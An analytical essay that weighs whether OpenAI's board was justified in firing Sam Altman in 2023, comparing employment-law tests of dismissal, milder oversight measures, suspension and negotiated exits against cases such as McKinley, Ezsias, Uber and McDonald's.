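Most directors would agree that a chief executive who knowingly gives his board a false safety report should go. They would agree less about one who misled it through carelessness, partly because people judge dismissals in two ways. On what could be called the sanction view, dismissal is a punishment and must match the misconduct. On the fitness view, it is a judgement about whether someone can do the job, as when an airline grounds a pilot who has failed an eye test, even though he has done nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, a board that cannot believe its chief executive cannot work with him, however little he is to blame.

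OpenAI's board drew on both views in its announcement. It accused Altman of not being consistently candid, which is a charge of misconduct, and it also judged his fitness for the job, saying it had lost confidence in his ability to lead.

### Dismissal as a sanction

The Supreme Court of Canada developed a careful version of the sanction view in *McKinley v. BC Tel* (2001). Martin McKinley, who worked for the telephone company BC Tel, had high blood pressure. According to Padda and Brandt's *Essentials*, he asked for a less stressful role while on medical leave, and the company dismissed him instead. When he sued, BC Tel argued that he had been dishonest and that it therefore had just cause, which is misconduct serious enough to justify dismissal without notice or pay in lieu.

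The lower courts disagreed about how bad a lie had to be to justify firing an employee. Canadian HR Reporter's *White lies may not be enough to fire an employee* explains that the trial court treated dishonesty as a matter of degree, while British Columbia's Court of Appeal held that any lie was enough. The Supreme Court of Canada sided with the trial court and restored most of what McKinley had won there, according to its *Judgments in Appeals and Leave Application* (2001).

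The judges held that a court must consider the circumstances and ask "whether the employee's dishonesty gave rise to a breakdown in the employment relationship". Dishonesty could do this if it violated an essential condition of the contract, broke the faith on which the job depends, or was directly inconsistent with the employee's duties. Lesser misconduct called for a lesser penalty, such as docked pay for a minor misuse of company property. So trust matters a great deal even on this version of the sanction view, because its loss makes dismissal a proportionate response to a lie.

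The Federal Court of Canada's *Canada Post Corporation v. Nicolas Mainville* (2018) shows how the test works. Mainville, a manager, had sent 34 personal parcels on his employer's account, worth about $1,700, and Canada Post fired him the day after staff reported it. An adjudicator believed his explanation that he had always done this openly and thought it was a perk. The adjudicator replaced the dismissal with a one-year suspension, and the Federal Court let that decision stand. The Ontario Bar Association's *Shalagin v Mercer Celgar Limited* describes a contrasting case, in which British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of an employee who had made secret recordings. The trial judge had found that he knew it was wrong.

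British courts give employers more discretion. In 1981 the judge Lord Denning wrote that there is "a band of reasonableness", within which one employer might dismiss an employee and another might keep him. A dismissal is unfair only if no reasonable employer would have chosen it. The following year, the judges in *Iceland Frozen Foods Ltd v Jones* warned tribunals not to substitute their own decision for the employer's.

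The band of reasonable responses can be wide. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Vaultex UK Ltd v Robert Bialas* (2024), a coin processor at a cash-handling company was dismissed for posting a racist joke on its intranet, apparently without realizing that it was racist. He had long service and a clean record, and he apologized profusely. A tribunal thought any reasonable employer would have stopped at a penalty such as a final written warning. The appeal panel overturned that decision and held that the dismissal was fair.

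Neither test governed OpenAI, whose bylaws let the board remove officers without cause, but both offer ways to judge whether firing Altman was proportionate. Under McKinley, the firing would be justified only if his dishonesty had broken the employment relationship. Under the British test, the directors would need to show only that they had investigated properly and that some reasonable boards would have dismissed him for what they believed he had done.

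### Dismissal as a judgement of fitness

Toner stated the fitness view most clearly in her 2024 podcast interview. She said the four directors who voted for removal "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", and Hetzner quotes her as calling this "a completely unworkable place to be in as a board". In Entrepreneur's longer quotation, she added that this was especially true for a board meant to provide independent oversight rather than just help the chief executive raise money.

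Her argument applies even if every false or missing report from Altman had an innocent cause, because directors would still have a problem if they could not believe the person they oversee.

British law recognizes a similar reason for dismissal. Andrew Ezsias was a surgeon in Wales whose nine senior colleagues told their hospital trust that they had no confidence in him. The trust suspended him, asked an outside personnel manager to investigate, and dismissed him almost two years later, with pay in lieu of notice. In 2011 the Employment Appeal Tribunal drew a "refined but important distinction" between dismissing Ezsias for conduct that had caused the breakdown in relationships and dismissing him for the breakdown itself. The trust had dismissed him for the breakdown, so it didn't have to use its disciplinary procedure, even though he was mostly responsible for it.

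That is close to Toner's reasoning, but the comparison is awkward because Ezsias's colleagues said they would consider resigning if he came back, whereas Altman's staff threatened to resign unless he did. Altman's relationship had broken down with four of his five fellow directors, whose job was to supervise him, though plainly not with most of OpenAI.

### Is trust all-or-nothing?

Toner's argument is strongest if the directors could believe nothing Altman said, but she probably didn't mean that. People usually trust one another on some subjects and not others. Altman told the board about his stake in Helion and openly raised his proposed donation to Will Hurd, so he evidently told them some things they needed to know. The main allegations concern safety reviews, product releases, his ownership of the Startup Fund and who sat on the board.

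Safety and Altman's own interests were central to the directors' work. They could not comfortably supervise OpenAI without trusting him on both, even if they believed him about everything else.

Distrust is also more likely to spread from one subject to the rest when directors can't predict where the next failure will be. Suppose a chief executive makes 100 reports to his board and five are false. If the false ones are always among his ten reports on safety approvals, the directors can check those ten and believe the other 90, but if they could be on any subject, the directors have to check all 100 or accept the risk.

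Altman's alleged false statements were fairly predictable in this sense. They mostly concerned what someone absent, such as the safety panel, McCauley or the company's lawyers, had decided or said, so a director could check them by asking that party. Omissions are harder to guard against, because directors can't check a report they never received. On the sanction view a lie is worse than an omission, but on the fitness view an omission may be worse, at least for a board that has good ways to check what it is told and few ways to discover what has been left out.

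Trust can also be restored, and how someone responds to an accusation is some of the best evidence of whether it will be. Mainville admitted the shipments at once, which helped persuade the adjudicator that Canada Post could trust him again. XpertHR's *Unfair dismissal* describes the opposite case, *Perkin v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2005), in which a senior executive made unfounded accusations of bullying and dishonesty at his disciplinary hearing. The Court of Appeal accepted that this had made it impossible for him to work with senior colleagues again, and that he should therefore get no compensation for his dismissal, even though the employer's procedure had been unfair.

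OpenAI's directors had no such evidence about Altman because they never held a hearing, but they did have a prediction. According to Gizmodo, Toner said two executives told the board they did not believe Altman could or would change. The executives were presumably Sutskever and Murati, though it is hard to see why Murati would have said this when she still wanted him to remain chief executive.

In the directors' defense, one more conversation might not have repaired much, because they had stopped believing Altman's explanations. Trust would probably have returned only after a long run of reports from him that the directors had checked and found accurate. That would have taken months and a board willing to keep him on while it checked.

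### Where the two views part

The two views agree about the clearest cases and disagree about some of the likelier ones.

| If Altman had... | Sanction view | Fitness view |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly misreported the GPT-4 approvals or McCauley's opinion of Toner | Dismissal fits | Unfit, unless he owned up and the directors had good reason to expect honesty afterwards |
| Said the same things carelessly, believing them | A warning | Possibly unfit, if he was likely to go on doing it |
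| Only failed to mention ChatGPT and the Startup Fund | A reprimand | Fit, if he would tell the board more once it asked |
| Given his executives conflicting stories but kept the board properly informed | A warning or coaching | Fit to report to the board, perhaps not to manage people |

If the directors were right that Altman had lied to them, dismissal was defensible on either view. If he had only been careless, the sanction view implies that he deserved a chance to improve before losing his job. His defense would be weaker on the fitness view, because careless reports would have left the directors just as misinformed.

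The directors also seem to need less evidence under the fitness view. They would need good reason to think that Altman's reports were unreliable and would stay that way, but they would not have to prove that he had lied.

Directors who dismiss a chief executive because they can't rely on him, without establishing that he is to blame, should say little about his honesty in public. Similarly, an airline that grounds a pilot over his eyesight shouldn't tell newspapers that he is reckless. The OpenAI board's decision is easiest to defend as a judgement of Altman's fitness for the job, but its announcement accused him of not being candid, and the directors needed evidence for that accusation.

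Neither view removes the need to consider milder measures, though only the sanction view asks whether they would have been punishment enough.

### Can "lost confidence" excuse any firing?

An employer can always say it has lost confidence in someone, and that claim is hard to disprove. The judge in Mainville's case wrote that lost trust must be assessed objectively, because an employer who dismisses someone "will necessarily claim that the relationship of trust is irreparably broken".

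British judges have had the same worry. Employment Cases Update's *Leach v The Office of Communications (OFCOM)* (2012) describes how the communications regulator dismissed a policy adviser after police warned that he was a risk to children. The facts are very different from Altman's. The regulator had not established that the police were right, and relied instead on a breakdown of trust. The Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal, partly because the regulator had pressed the police for details and heard the man's reply. But Lord Justice Mummery warned that lost trust is not "a convenient label to stick on any situation" in which an employer feels let down. The judges who heard the case earlier had also said that the employer needed to identify why it could no longer employ him.

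Employers sometimes lose when they cite lost confidence as the reason for a dismissal. Mondaq's *Loss Of Trust And Confidence Not 'Some Other Substantial Reason'* describes a company that dismissed an employee, Mr Summers, after a confrontational dispute over his terms of employment. The dismissal was unfair because there was no evidence that they could not work together.

OpenAI's directors would have met part of this standard. They could name specific incidents, several of which bore directly on their duty to oversee safety, so their loss of confidence was more than dislike. They would have had more trouble showing that they could not work with Altman, because they had not confronted him with their doubts and seen how he responded.

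A harder version of the objection is that if removal doesn't depend on blame, it is not obvious why the chief executive should leave rather than the directors who distrust him. Three of the four directors who voted to remove Altman lost their board seats when he returned. The best reply is that the board's job is to supervise the chief executive, and it could not do that if the directors had to leave whenever they distrusted him. But their distrust still has to be reasonable, since an overly suspicious board could fire several honest chief executives.

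The fitness view therefore needs its own objective test, which is whether a reasonable director who knew what these directors knew would have stopped relying on Altman. Many probably would have had serious doubts, but fewer would have decided before asking him that those doubts could not be resolved.

### Does the sanction view coddle chief executives?

Courts developed tests like McKinley's largely for people who have little power over their employers and may struggle to find other work. Altman was one of the best-known executives in technology. It may seem absurd to give him the protections of a postal manager, especially when the public has an interest in how well his board controls him.

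The objection has some force, but the tests already account for a person's position. Mondaq's *Workplace Policies Key in BC Court of Appeal Decision* describes an IT employee who was supposed to open confidential documents only as the privacy policies allowed. The courts accepted that the employee held a position of substantial trust, and that breaching that trust was a fundamental breakdown in the employment relationship. Few people hold a position of greater trust than a chief executive whose directors rely on him for news of safety reviews. A sanction test, properly applied, would hold Altman to a stricter standard than a junior employee who told the same lie.

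Judges also accept that a company may dismiss a chief executive who is not at fault. In *Kenneth Cobley v Forward Technology Industries Plc* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that new shareholders' wish for a new board was a substantial reason to dismiss the company's long-serving chief executive, who had lost his seat as a director. On that reasoning, a board may replace its chief executive more freely than it may replace a junior employee.

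The objection also overstates how much protection junior employees have. The coin processor lost his job over one joke, despite his record and his apologies, and his dismissal was upheld in law. But he did get a disciplinary meeting before the decision. OpenAI's directors could have given Altman a similar meeting without treating him as a junior employee.

Altman needed his livelihood protected much less than most people do, since Microsoft offered him a new research lab within three days of his firing. He had more to lose in reputation, which the board put at risk mainly by what it said about him.

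## Would a reprimand or closer oversight have worked?

A board can change how its chief executive works without firing him. By November 2023, the four directors who distrusted Altman apparently had enough votes to warn him, replace the chair, add directors and decide which employees reported to the board. Firing him was necessary only if such measures would have failed, even in combination.

### What could the directors have imposed?

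| Measure | What it would have involved | Allegations it would have addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Written warning | A letter naming the incidents, what had to change, and that his job was at risk | False statements about the GPT-4 approvals and McCauley |
| Coaching | Regular sessions with an outside adviser, who would report progress to the board | Conflicting promises to executives |
| Disclosure rules | A list of events he had to report in writing, with deadlines | ChatGPT, the India test, the Startup Fund |
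| Direct reporting lines | The general counsel and the safety panel would report to the directors as well as to him | GPT-4 approvals, GPT-4 Turbo, the India test |
| Independent chair | Someone who did not work for Altman would run the board | Resistance to oversight |
| New directors | More outsiders, including an AI safety expert | The deadlock, the attempts to remove Toner and D'Angelo |
| Conflicts policy | A yearly declaration of every outside interest, however nominal | The Startup Fund |

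Direct reporting lines look the most useful, because they would not have depended on Altman's honesty. If the safety panel had copied its decisions to the directors, they would have seen whether it had approved one GPT-4 feature or three. Kwon, the general counsel, could have told them whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. According to Piedmont Exedra's account of Toner's testimony, Altman told the board itself that the model did not need a review, and OpenAI released it without one. Murati's account differs, and regular reports from the panel would have shown which account was right.

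But Kwon worked for Altman, and might have hesitated to contradict him in front of the board. To make the arrangement work, the directors would have needed a say in Kwon's pay and dismissal, as many boards have with their head of internal audit.

Disclosure rules would have depended more on Altman's cooperation. Their main advantage would have been to remove his excuses. He could plausibly say that he had not thought a chatbot built on an old model was worth an email to the board, but not if the directors had told him in writing to report every public release. If he had still kept quiet, the board would have had a clear breach to act on instead of a disputed pattern of behavior.

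There is some evidence that Altman would have followed a conflicts policy. He and Brockman disclosed their stakes in Helion and did not vote on the deal, according to Piedmont Exedra. A policy that counted legal ownership as an interest would have made clear that the Startup Fund counted too.

No policy could have stopped Altman from misquoting one director to another in private. The directors protected themselves against that by comparing what he had told each of them. An independent chair could have helped by requiring anyone who wanted to remove a director to write to the whole board. Brockman, who chaired the board while working for Altman, was badly placed to insist on that.

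### What had the board already tried?

The directors had tried informal versions of some of these measures. Toner said on the podcast that Altman was their main source of information about the company, and that they had been trying to improve the board's processes before the autumn of 2023. It is unclear what improvements they tried to make or how far they got.

Zilis said the directors had also complained about the lack of communication over ChatGPT. Khaleej Times reported that when a lawyer asked whether she had raised concerns about Altman internally, she said "there had been a couple of instances". These complaints could have served as an informal warning if they reached Altman and he understood what he had to do differently, but her reported answers do not establish either.

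Extra scrutiny had worked better. The directors had found out about the GPT-4 approvals and the Startup Fund for themselves, and their request for screenshots had led Sutskever to write his memo. But D'Angelo asked about the fund only because of a conversation at a dinner, and a board can't rely on chance conversations to oversee a CEO.

Altman's response to objections was mixed. He dropped the political donation when the independent directors objected, but by Toner's account he agreed to raise D'Angelo's alleged conflict of interest with D'Angelo and never properly did. After the directors complained about ChatGPT, he still did not tell them about the Startup Fund, though he may not have seen the connection.

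The board's most sustained effort was its search for new directors, and it failed. In thezvi's account, the board had started with nine members, but three he considers Altman's allies left and nobody replaced them. He blames Altman's "incompetence" for the vacancies, since Altman could have brought in loyal replacements. The remaining six, three executives and three independent directors, argued for months about whom to add.

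That deadlock ended once Sutskever sided with the independent directors. Under the 2016 bylaws, the four of them could apparently have elected new directors over Altman's objection, just as they could remove existing ones. If two new outside directors had agreed with them, they would have had a six-to-two majority, which would have survived Sutskever's later change of mind. The new directors could also have looked at the evidence without being influenced by years of irritation. Any candidate might have told Altman, and recruiting would have taken time, but the board had already been discussing candidates for months.

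No director is known to have given Altman a formal warning. None seems to have said publicly that the board wrote to him about his candor, told him his job was at risk or set a deadline for him to improve. The board could have done some of this privately, since boards rarely publish such letters. But a warning that Altman had ignored would have been a strong answer to Toner's critics, and she had the chance to mention one both on the podcast and in her deposition.

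### Why the directors thought a warning would fail

Much of the oversight a board can impose depends partly on information from the chief executive. He fills in the conflicts form, decides whether an event is important enough to report and gives an executive coach his side of the story. A dishonest chief executive can meet the formal requirements and still mislead the board, and having a procedure may make the directors less watchful.

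The directors also expected Altman to fight back. Sutskever thought Altman would make their discussions "disappear". In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, Toner said it was clear to all of them that Altman would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board before it could fire him. He would have learned from a written warning exactly what worried the directors, and probably who had been talking to them.

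They had some grounds for this fear. Altman was trying to remove Toner, and by her account had tried to ease out D'Angelo as well. thezvi, summarizing Hagey's reporting, says that after Murati criticized Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. A manager might have good reasons to invite human resources to a tense meeting. But if Altman was trying to keep her criticism from the directors, he was obstructing the people a milder measure would have relied on. She eventually spoke to the directors anyway.

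And if the two executives who told the board that Altman would not change were right, coaching would have been a waste of time.

Delay was also risky because the directors who wanted Altman out could have lost their four-to-two majority. To remove Toner, Altman needed two of those four to side with him and Brockman, and Sutskever had at one point supported removing her. Without Toner, the other three could still have outvoted Altman and Brockman, but if one of them had then changed sides, Altman would have controlled the board. With Toner still on the board, one defection would only have produced a tie.

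Sutskever testified that removing Altman became feasible only after several directors had left in quick succession, for different reasons. The four directors who fired him could reasonably have thought that they would not get another chance to do so.

Suppose, for illustration, that a warning had a one-in-three chance of making Altman reliable, and that if it failed, the directors would lose their majority half the time. There would then be three equally likely outcomes: the warning works and nobody is fired, it fails but the directors can still fire him, or it fails and they can no longer remove him. Directors who thought the future of AGI was at stake might sensibly refuse that gamble, even though a warning had a substantial chance of working.

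### Was dismissal the only way to surprise him?

Whether a lesser measure would have worked depends on how Altman would have reacted to a warning, which the directors never tested. The closest evidence is his behavior after the firing. He told the jury that he had accepted the board's decision before the directors reversed course, Daily Journal reported. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that he and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been an "evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra.

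If those reports were accurate, the directors were right that Altman would fight, but he did so after they had fired him. A lesser measure, such as a disclosure rule or having the general counsel report to the board, would have given him much less reason to revolt, and few employees would have threatened to resign over it.

The fear of a counterattack also justified secrecy more than it justified dismissal. The four directors could have prepared milder measures just as quietly. On 17 November, they could have replaced Brockman as chair, taken control of decisions about Kwon's pay and dismissal, told the safety panel to report to them and given Altman a written warning. Altman would have learned of these measures all at once, too late to talk anyone out of them.

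A real weakness of a reprimand or closer oversight is that Altman would have remained chief executive, with months to persuade, recruit or wear down the people supervising him. He ran the company full-time, while the independent directors had other jobs. But dismissal needed staff support even more than closer oversight did, and the directors had not secured it.

Their narrow majority poses a similar problem for the argument. If the directors could not trust Sutskever to stand by a warning, they had even less reason to trust him to stand by a dismissal, which was harder to support and which he abandoned within days. A warning would also have suited Murati, who wanted Altman to manage better and keep his job. With her support, the directors might have kept their best independent source of information about him.

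Most chief executives are good at office politics, and most would resist a reprimand if they saw it coming. If that justifies skipping the reprimand, a board can nearly always skip it. The directors would also never find out if they were wrong, because an executive fired without warning has no chance to improve.

A board should go straight to dismissal only if it has evidence that the executive has already tried to undermine its oversight, and good reason to think it could not stop him from undermining a milder measure. OpenAI's directors had evidence that Altman had tried to remove people who supervised him, though he disputes Toner's version of events. They had much weaker grounds for thinking he could undermine every milder measure, because they had just gained the votes to add directors and change the reporting lines, and did not try either.

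### The safeguards of March 2024

OpenAI later adopted many of the measures that the previous board could have tried. When Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023, he did not get his board seat back, and Taylor, who did not work at OpenAI, became chair. In March 2024, when the WilmerHale review ended, OpenAI announced three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board at the same time.

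The company also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created more board committees, including one for mission and strategy. It set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report problems.

D'Angelo, who served on both boards, had voted to dismiss Altman in November. In March, Taylor announced that the directors had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. D'Angelo was presumably among them, which would mean that at least one of the four directors who had lost confidence in Altman came to accept him under closer supervision. He may have changed his mind about Altman, or he may simply have seen the consequences of firing him. The other directors knew those consequences too, because nearly all the staff had recently threatened to leave. The board's decision to keep Altman and add safeguards is therefore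 only modest evidence that safeguards would have been enough in November.

The changes addressed some of the allegations better than others. By April 2024, Altman had handed over control of the Startup Fund. Whether or not the stronger conflicts policy prompted this, the change of ownership ended that problem, and he kept his job. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that his investments in companies that deal with OpenAI were still an issue in May 2026. But a disclosure policy is meant to prevent people from hiding conflicts of interest, rather than from having any.

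Two months after OpenAI announced the hotline, Vox revealed that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they broke a promise not to disparage the company. Hetzner reports that this clause was a major reason few former staff had spoken out. Altman said he had not known about the clause but should have, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The clause restricted what people said after leaving, so current employees could still have used the hotline. But employees may be slow to trust an anonymous hotline at a company that makes departing staff promise not to disparage it.

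If Altman really did not know about the clause, the episode shows careless management rather than another failure of candor. It would also mean that the information had not reached him, which is a problem for any board that relies on him to pass it on.

The March changes did much less to help the directors check what they heard about safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors, according to Piedmont Exedra. Later in 2024, the board added Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, and made him chair of a new safety committee. Toner said Altman had been slow to appoint that kind of expert.

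Meanwhile, the directors were losing people they could have asked. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for keeping very capable AI under human control. At the end of the year, it told Campbell that it would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of AGI. A safety committee can ask better questions than a board of generalists, but it still needs employees who know the answers and feel free to give them.

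The Deployment Safety Board had apparently improved before the firing. Toner testified that its procedures became "less slapdash" while she was a director, though at her deposition she still worried about its "fragility", Piedmont Exedra reported. The improvement at least slightly supports the case for patient reform, since it happened while Altman was in charge. Her later worry carries less weight because she had left the board in 2023 and could no longer observe the panel from inside.

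### Has Altman been candid since?

Taylor has consistently said that Altman has been candid. In May 2024, he and Summers defended Altman's openness and added that he was "consistently collegial with his management team", as Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported. Taylor vouched for him again under oath two years later. If he is right, the executives who told the prior board that Altman could not change were too pessimistic, at least about how he treats directors.

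The prior board might not have been able to get the same result with a letter of reprimand. Taylor's board had more members, more experience of running large organizations and a chair who did not work for Altman. It also began work just after Altman was fired. The firing may have served as a warning, though a very damaging one, from which he learned more about candor than from any policy.

Taylor also can't know about anything that Altman hasn't told him and nobody else has brought up. The earlier directors would not have complained about the Startup Fund in 2022 either, because they did not know who owned it. Two years of apparent candor is still some evidence in Altman's favor, especially since many journalists and former employees, as well as Musk's lawyers, have been looking for counterexamples.

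Some critics think Altman is candid with the new board because it poses no threat to him. thezvi wrote in 2025 that Altman effectively controlled OpenAI and that his assurances that the board could fire him meant "very little" in practice. An executive has little reason to hide his plans from directors who will not stop them. Removing Altman also now requires a two-thirds vote, so he has less to fear from a warning by the board. But thezvi was judging from outside, and a board that rarely overrules its chief executive may simply agree with him.

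Most of the later complaints concern people other than the directors. Jan Leike, who jointly led the disbanded safety team, said when he resigned in May 2024 that management had no intention of giving his team the resources it had promised. That resembles what Sutskever said about conflicting promises, and it fits poorly with the new board's description of Altman as collegial. In June 2025, Fortune described the "OpenAI Files", a critical report, much of it about Altman and other leaders. The concerns about him in Fortune's account went back to the firing and to what Murati and Sutskever had said at the time. Neither Leike's complaint nor those older concerns show that Altman has misled Taylor's board, but Leike's does suggest that the safeguards had not, by May 2024, changed how Altman's management treated some of the staff the board relies on.

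In a 2024 *Economist* article quoted by Hetzner, Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". If they are right, hotlines and committees will eventually fail whenever they threaten enough revenue. But a new chief executive would have faced the same investors and the same need for computing power, so their argument is also a reason to doubt how much the board could have achieved by replacing Altman.

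## Would suspension or a negotiated exit have cost less?

Even if the directors were right that Altman would gradually weaken any closer oversight, they could have suspended him while outsiders investigated, or negotiated his departure, instead of firing him immediately. Either would have taken longer and let Altman learn of the board's doubts while he still had influence, which the directors were trying to avoid.

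### Suspension during an inquiry

A board that suspends its chief executive normally puts him on paid leave, transfers his powers to an acting chief executive, and hires an outside law firm that reports to the independent directors. It also tells him not to discuss the inquiry with staff. The lawyers collect documents, interview witnesses and put the allegations to him. The directors then reinstate him, perhaps with conditions, or remove him. Ralph Cotran's employer completed a similar process in two weeks.

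OpenAI's directors could have kept their inquiry short by limiting it to questions that records or a few interviews could settle, such as how many GPT-4 features the safety panel had approved. The inquiry would have given Altman a hearing, which he did not get before he was fired. The directors could also have announced it truthfully without accusing him of anything, by saying that they had asked a law firm to review how management kept the board informed.

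Suspension is also easier to reverse than firing. If directors find that the allegations are weaker than they thought, they can bring the chief executive back and have a fair chance of keeping their own seats. Most of the directors who fired Altman lost theirs.

Choosing someone to run OpenAI in the meantime would have been awkward. Murati was the obvious candidate, but she had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, so she would have been managing the other witnesses while investigators checked her story. Brockman was close to Altman, and Sutskever had written a memo about Brockman too. An outsider would have been neutral, but employees would not have welcomed one. Field reported that when the board replaced Murati with Shear, employees complained in their letter that this was "against the best interests of the company".

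The board also could not have kept a suspension quiet. Reporters would have heard about it within hours, and many people would have assumed that Altman was on his way out. Customers and investors might have put off decisions until they knew who would be in charge. Altman would have had weeks to rally supporters, and he would have kept his vote unless the directors also removed him from the board. The directors would have faced constant pressure to end the inquiry early. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner later accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman even during the actual crisis, which lasted only five days.

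Suspensions can also last a long time. The Welsh hospital trust that suspended Andrew Ezsias took almost two years to dismiss him. WilmerHale's review took about three months, which is a long time for an AI company to be run by an interim chief executive.

Still, an inquiry with an end date would have given Altman's supporters less to object to. Their letter criticized "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman", and Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Lopatto and Field. Some employees would have wanted Altman back whatever the process, but the board could have asked the others to wait a few weeks for the lawyers to report. Microsoft would also have found it harder to justify hiring OpenAI's whole staff if Altman might return as chief executive by Christmas.

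### A negotiated exit

In a negotiated exit, the directors would have told Altman privately that they wanted a new chief executive and offered him terms. They would have agreed with him on a leaving date, a successor, a handover period, what would happen to his board seat, and a public statement both sides accepted. The directors could still have fired him if he refused, which would have given him a reason to agree.

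Boards usually secure a quiet departure by letting the executive keep shares he would otherwise lose. Altman had no equity in OpenAI, so the directors would have had to offer him mainly their silence about why he was leaving. They would have given up little by doing so, since they were unwilling to give details anyway. But a board that removes someone for a lack of candor can hardly give its staff a false reason for his departure, so it would have needed a bland but true statement, for example that he and the board disagreed about how the board should oversee the company.

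By negotiating, the board would also have learned whether its plan could work. An agreed departure needs a successor who wants the job and will defend the change to staff. According to Toner, Murati did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. The directors could have dealt with that condition much more easily before announcing Altman's departure than afterward.

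The board could have involved Microsoft before firing Altman. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that a director should have contacted him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", Courthouse News reported. Nadella might have used the warning to defend Altman, but he also had to reassure customers, and a planned handover would have made that easier.

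It is unclear whether Altman would have agreed to leave. Early on the Monday after the firing, he texted Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". This is weak evidence that he would have accepted an offer a week earlier, because he had already lost the job and told her in the same exchange that he and Nadella thought it was time to prepare a "plan b". He might instead have treated a private offer as a warning and started calling investors. The directors could have reduced that risk by giving him only a day or two to answer and having the dismissal papers ready.

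### Kalanick, Easterbrook and Altman's own earlier exit

Travis Kalanick left the ride-hailing company Uber in 2017 after Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, led an outside inquiry into its culture. On 11 June, the board unanimously adopted all of Holder's recommendations. According to Fortune (2017), these included reducing Kalanick's authority and sharing his responsibilities with other executives. Two days later, Kalanick went on indefinite leave, citing his mother's recent death. He resigned on 20 June, after pressure from investors.

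According to a separate Fortune (2017) report, Uber director Arianna Huffington said Kalanick's leave was solely his decision, so it was not really a suspension. But it suggests that leave can be unstable. Once a chief executive steps aside, people start to imagine the company without him, and those who want him gone may not wait for him to come back. At OpenAI, the people with money at stake wanted Altman back, so leave might have ended with his return.

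Uber's staff protested too. In less than 12 hours, more than 1,100 of them, nearly 10 percent of the workforce, signed a letter asking for Kalanick to return in an operational role, according to Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return*. At OpenAI, more than 90 percent signed. The inquiry may explain part of the difference, because Uber's employees had at least some idea why their boss was leaving. But Uber had also been through months of public scandal, and nobody had offered to hire its whole staff.

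Kalanick remained a director after he resigned as Uber's chief executive, as Business Insider's *Uber employees are conflicted over Travis Kalanick's resignation* noted. OpenAI's directors would have been unwise to let Altman stay on the board, because their complaints included his attempts to influence who sat on it.

The McDonald's case is the main warning against a quick deal. In November 2019, the company removed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a relationship with an employee that broke company policy. The board treated his departure as a termination without cause, which let him keep stock options and share awards worth almost $44 million that he would otherwise have forfeited, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023). The company's press release and Easterbrook's farewell letter both described a "single" inappropriate relationship, which he allegedly knew was untrue,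 according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Charged McDonalds For Public Disclosure Violations*.

CBS News' *Feds charge former McDonald's CEO with misleading investors* reported that a later internal investigation found more conduct that Easterbrook had not disclosed. McDonald's sued him, and in January 2023 the SEC (2023) charged him with misleading investors about why he had left. It also charged McDonald's over what the company had told shareholders about the separation agreement. Easterbrook accepted a $400,000 penalty and a five-year ban from public company boards without admitting or denying the findings, according to The Independent's *Ex-McDonald’s CEO whose separation agreement was valued at $105m charged by SEC*.

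OpenAI's directors would have had a similar problem in negotiating with Altman. They believed he kept things from them, and he would have known better than they did what else might come out. With no equity at stake, they had less money to lose than McDonald's, but they risked issuing a statement that later proved false. They could have protected themselves by finishing an inquiry before agreeing on terms, or by making the terms void if Altman had concealed anything important.

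Altman had stopped running Y Combinator in 2019. Sutskever claimed in his memo that the firm had pushed Altman out for managing it badly. Paul Graham, its co-founder, denies wanting him to leave and says the firm only asked him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI.

Graham's and Sutskever's accounts are more alike than they sound, because someone who isn't allowed to keep both jobs is under pressure to leave one. They differ over whether the firm was unhappy with how Altman had run it. Graham's account is better evidence because he took part, while Sutskever heard the story third-hand. However, Graham has some reason to be gracious about a former colleague and to protect his firm's reputation.

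Altman's quiet departure from the firm had a drawback either way. If the firm pushed him out for bad management, its discretion kept a useful warning from OpenAI's board. If it did not, the lack of a clear public explanation left room for a rumor that ended up in a memo arguing for his dismissal. His departure is also weak evidence of whether he would have left quietly in 2023, because in 2019 he had OpenAI to go to.

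### What did outright dismissal cost?

The most visible damage from the firing was the staff revolt. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter threatening to quit, and Field puts the eventual number above 750. They never had to carry out the threat, and some would probably have stayed, since signing a letter is easy once most of your colleagues have signed it.

However, Microsoft had made leaving unusually easy. Nadella testified that within 24 hours Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's employees, and that it expected to spend nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reported. Heath found the same figure in a text exchange from that week about paying employees for their OpenAI shares, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares included. Divided evenly among 770 people, $25 billion would be more than $30 million each, though the actual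 amounts were surely very uneven. Employees with that much at stake had good reason to want the crisis over, whatever they thought of Altman's honesty.

The directors also lost Sutskever's support. By Monday 20 November, he was saying that he "deeply" regretted his part in the firing and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, 2023). He told the court why he had changed sides: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (quoted in Calcalist). He had about $4 billion in vested shares at the time, but said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing them. That is believable given how he spoke about OpenAI in court: "I felt like I put my life into it" (WIRED, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*).

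He never said that he had come to trust Altman again, so a slower measure might have kept his support.

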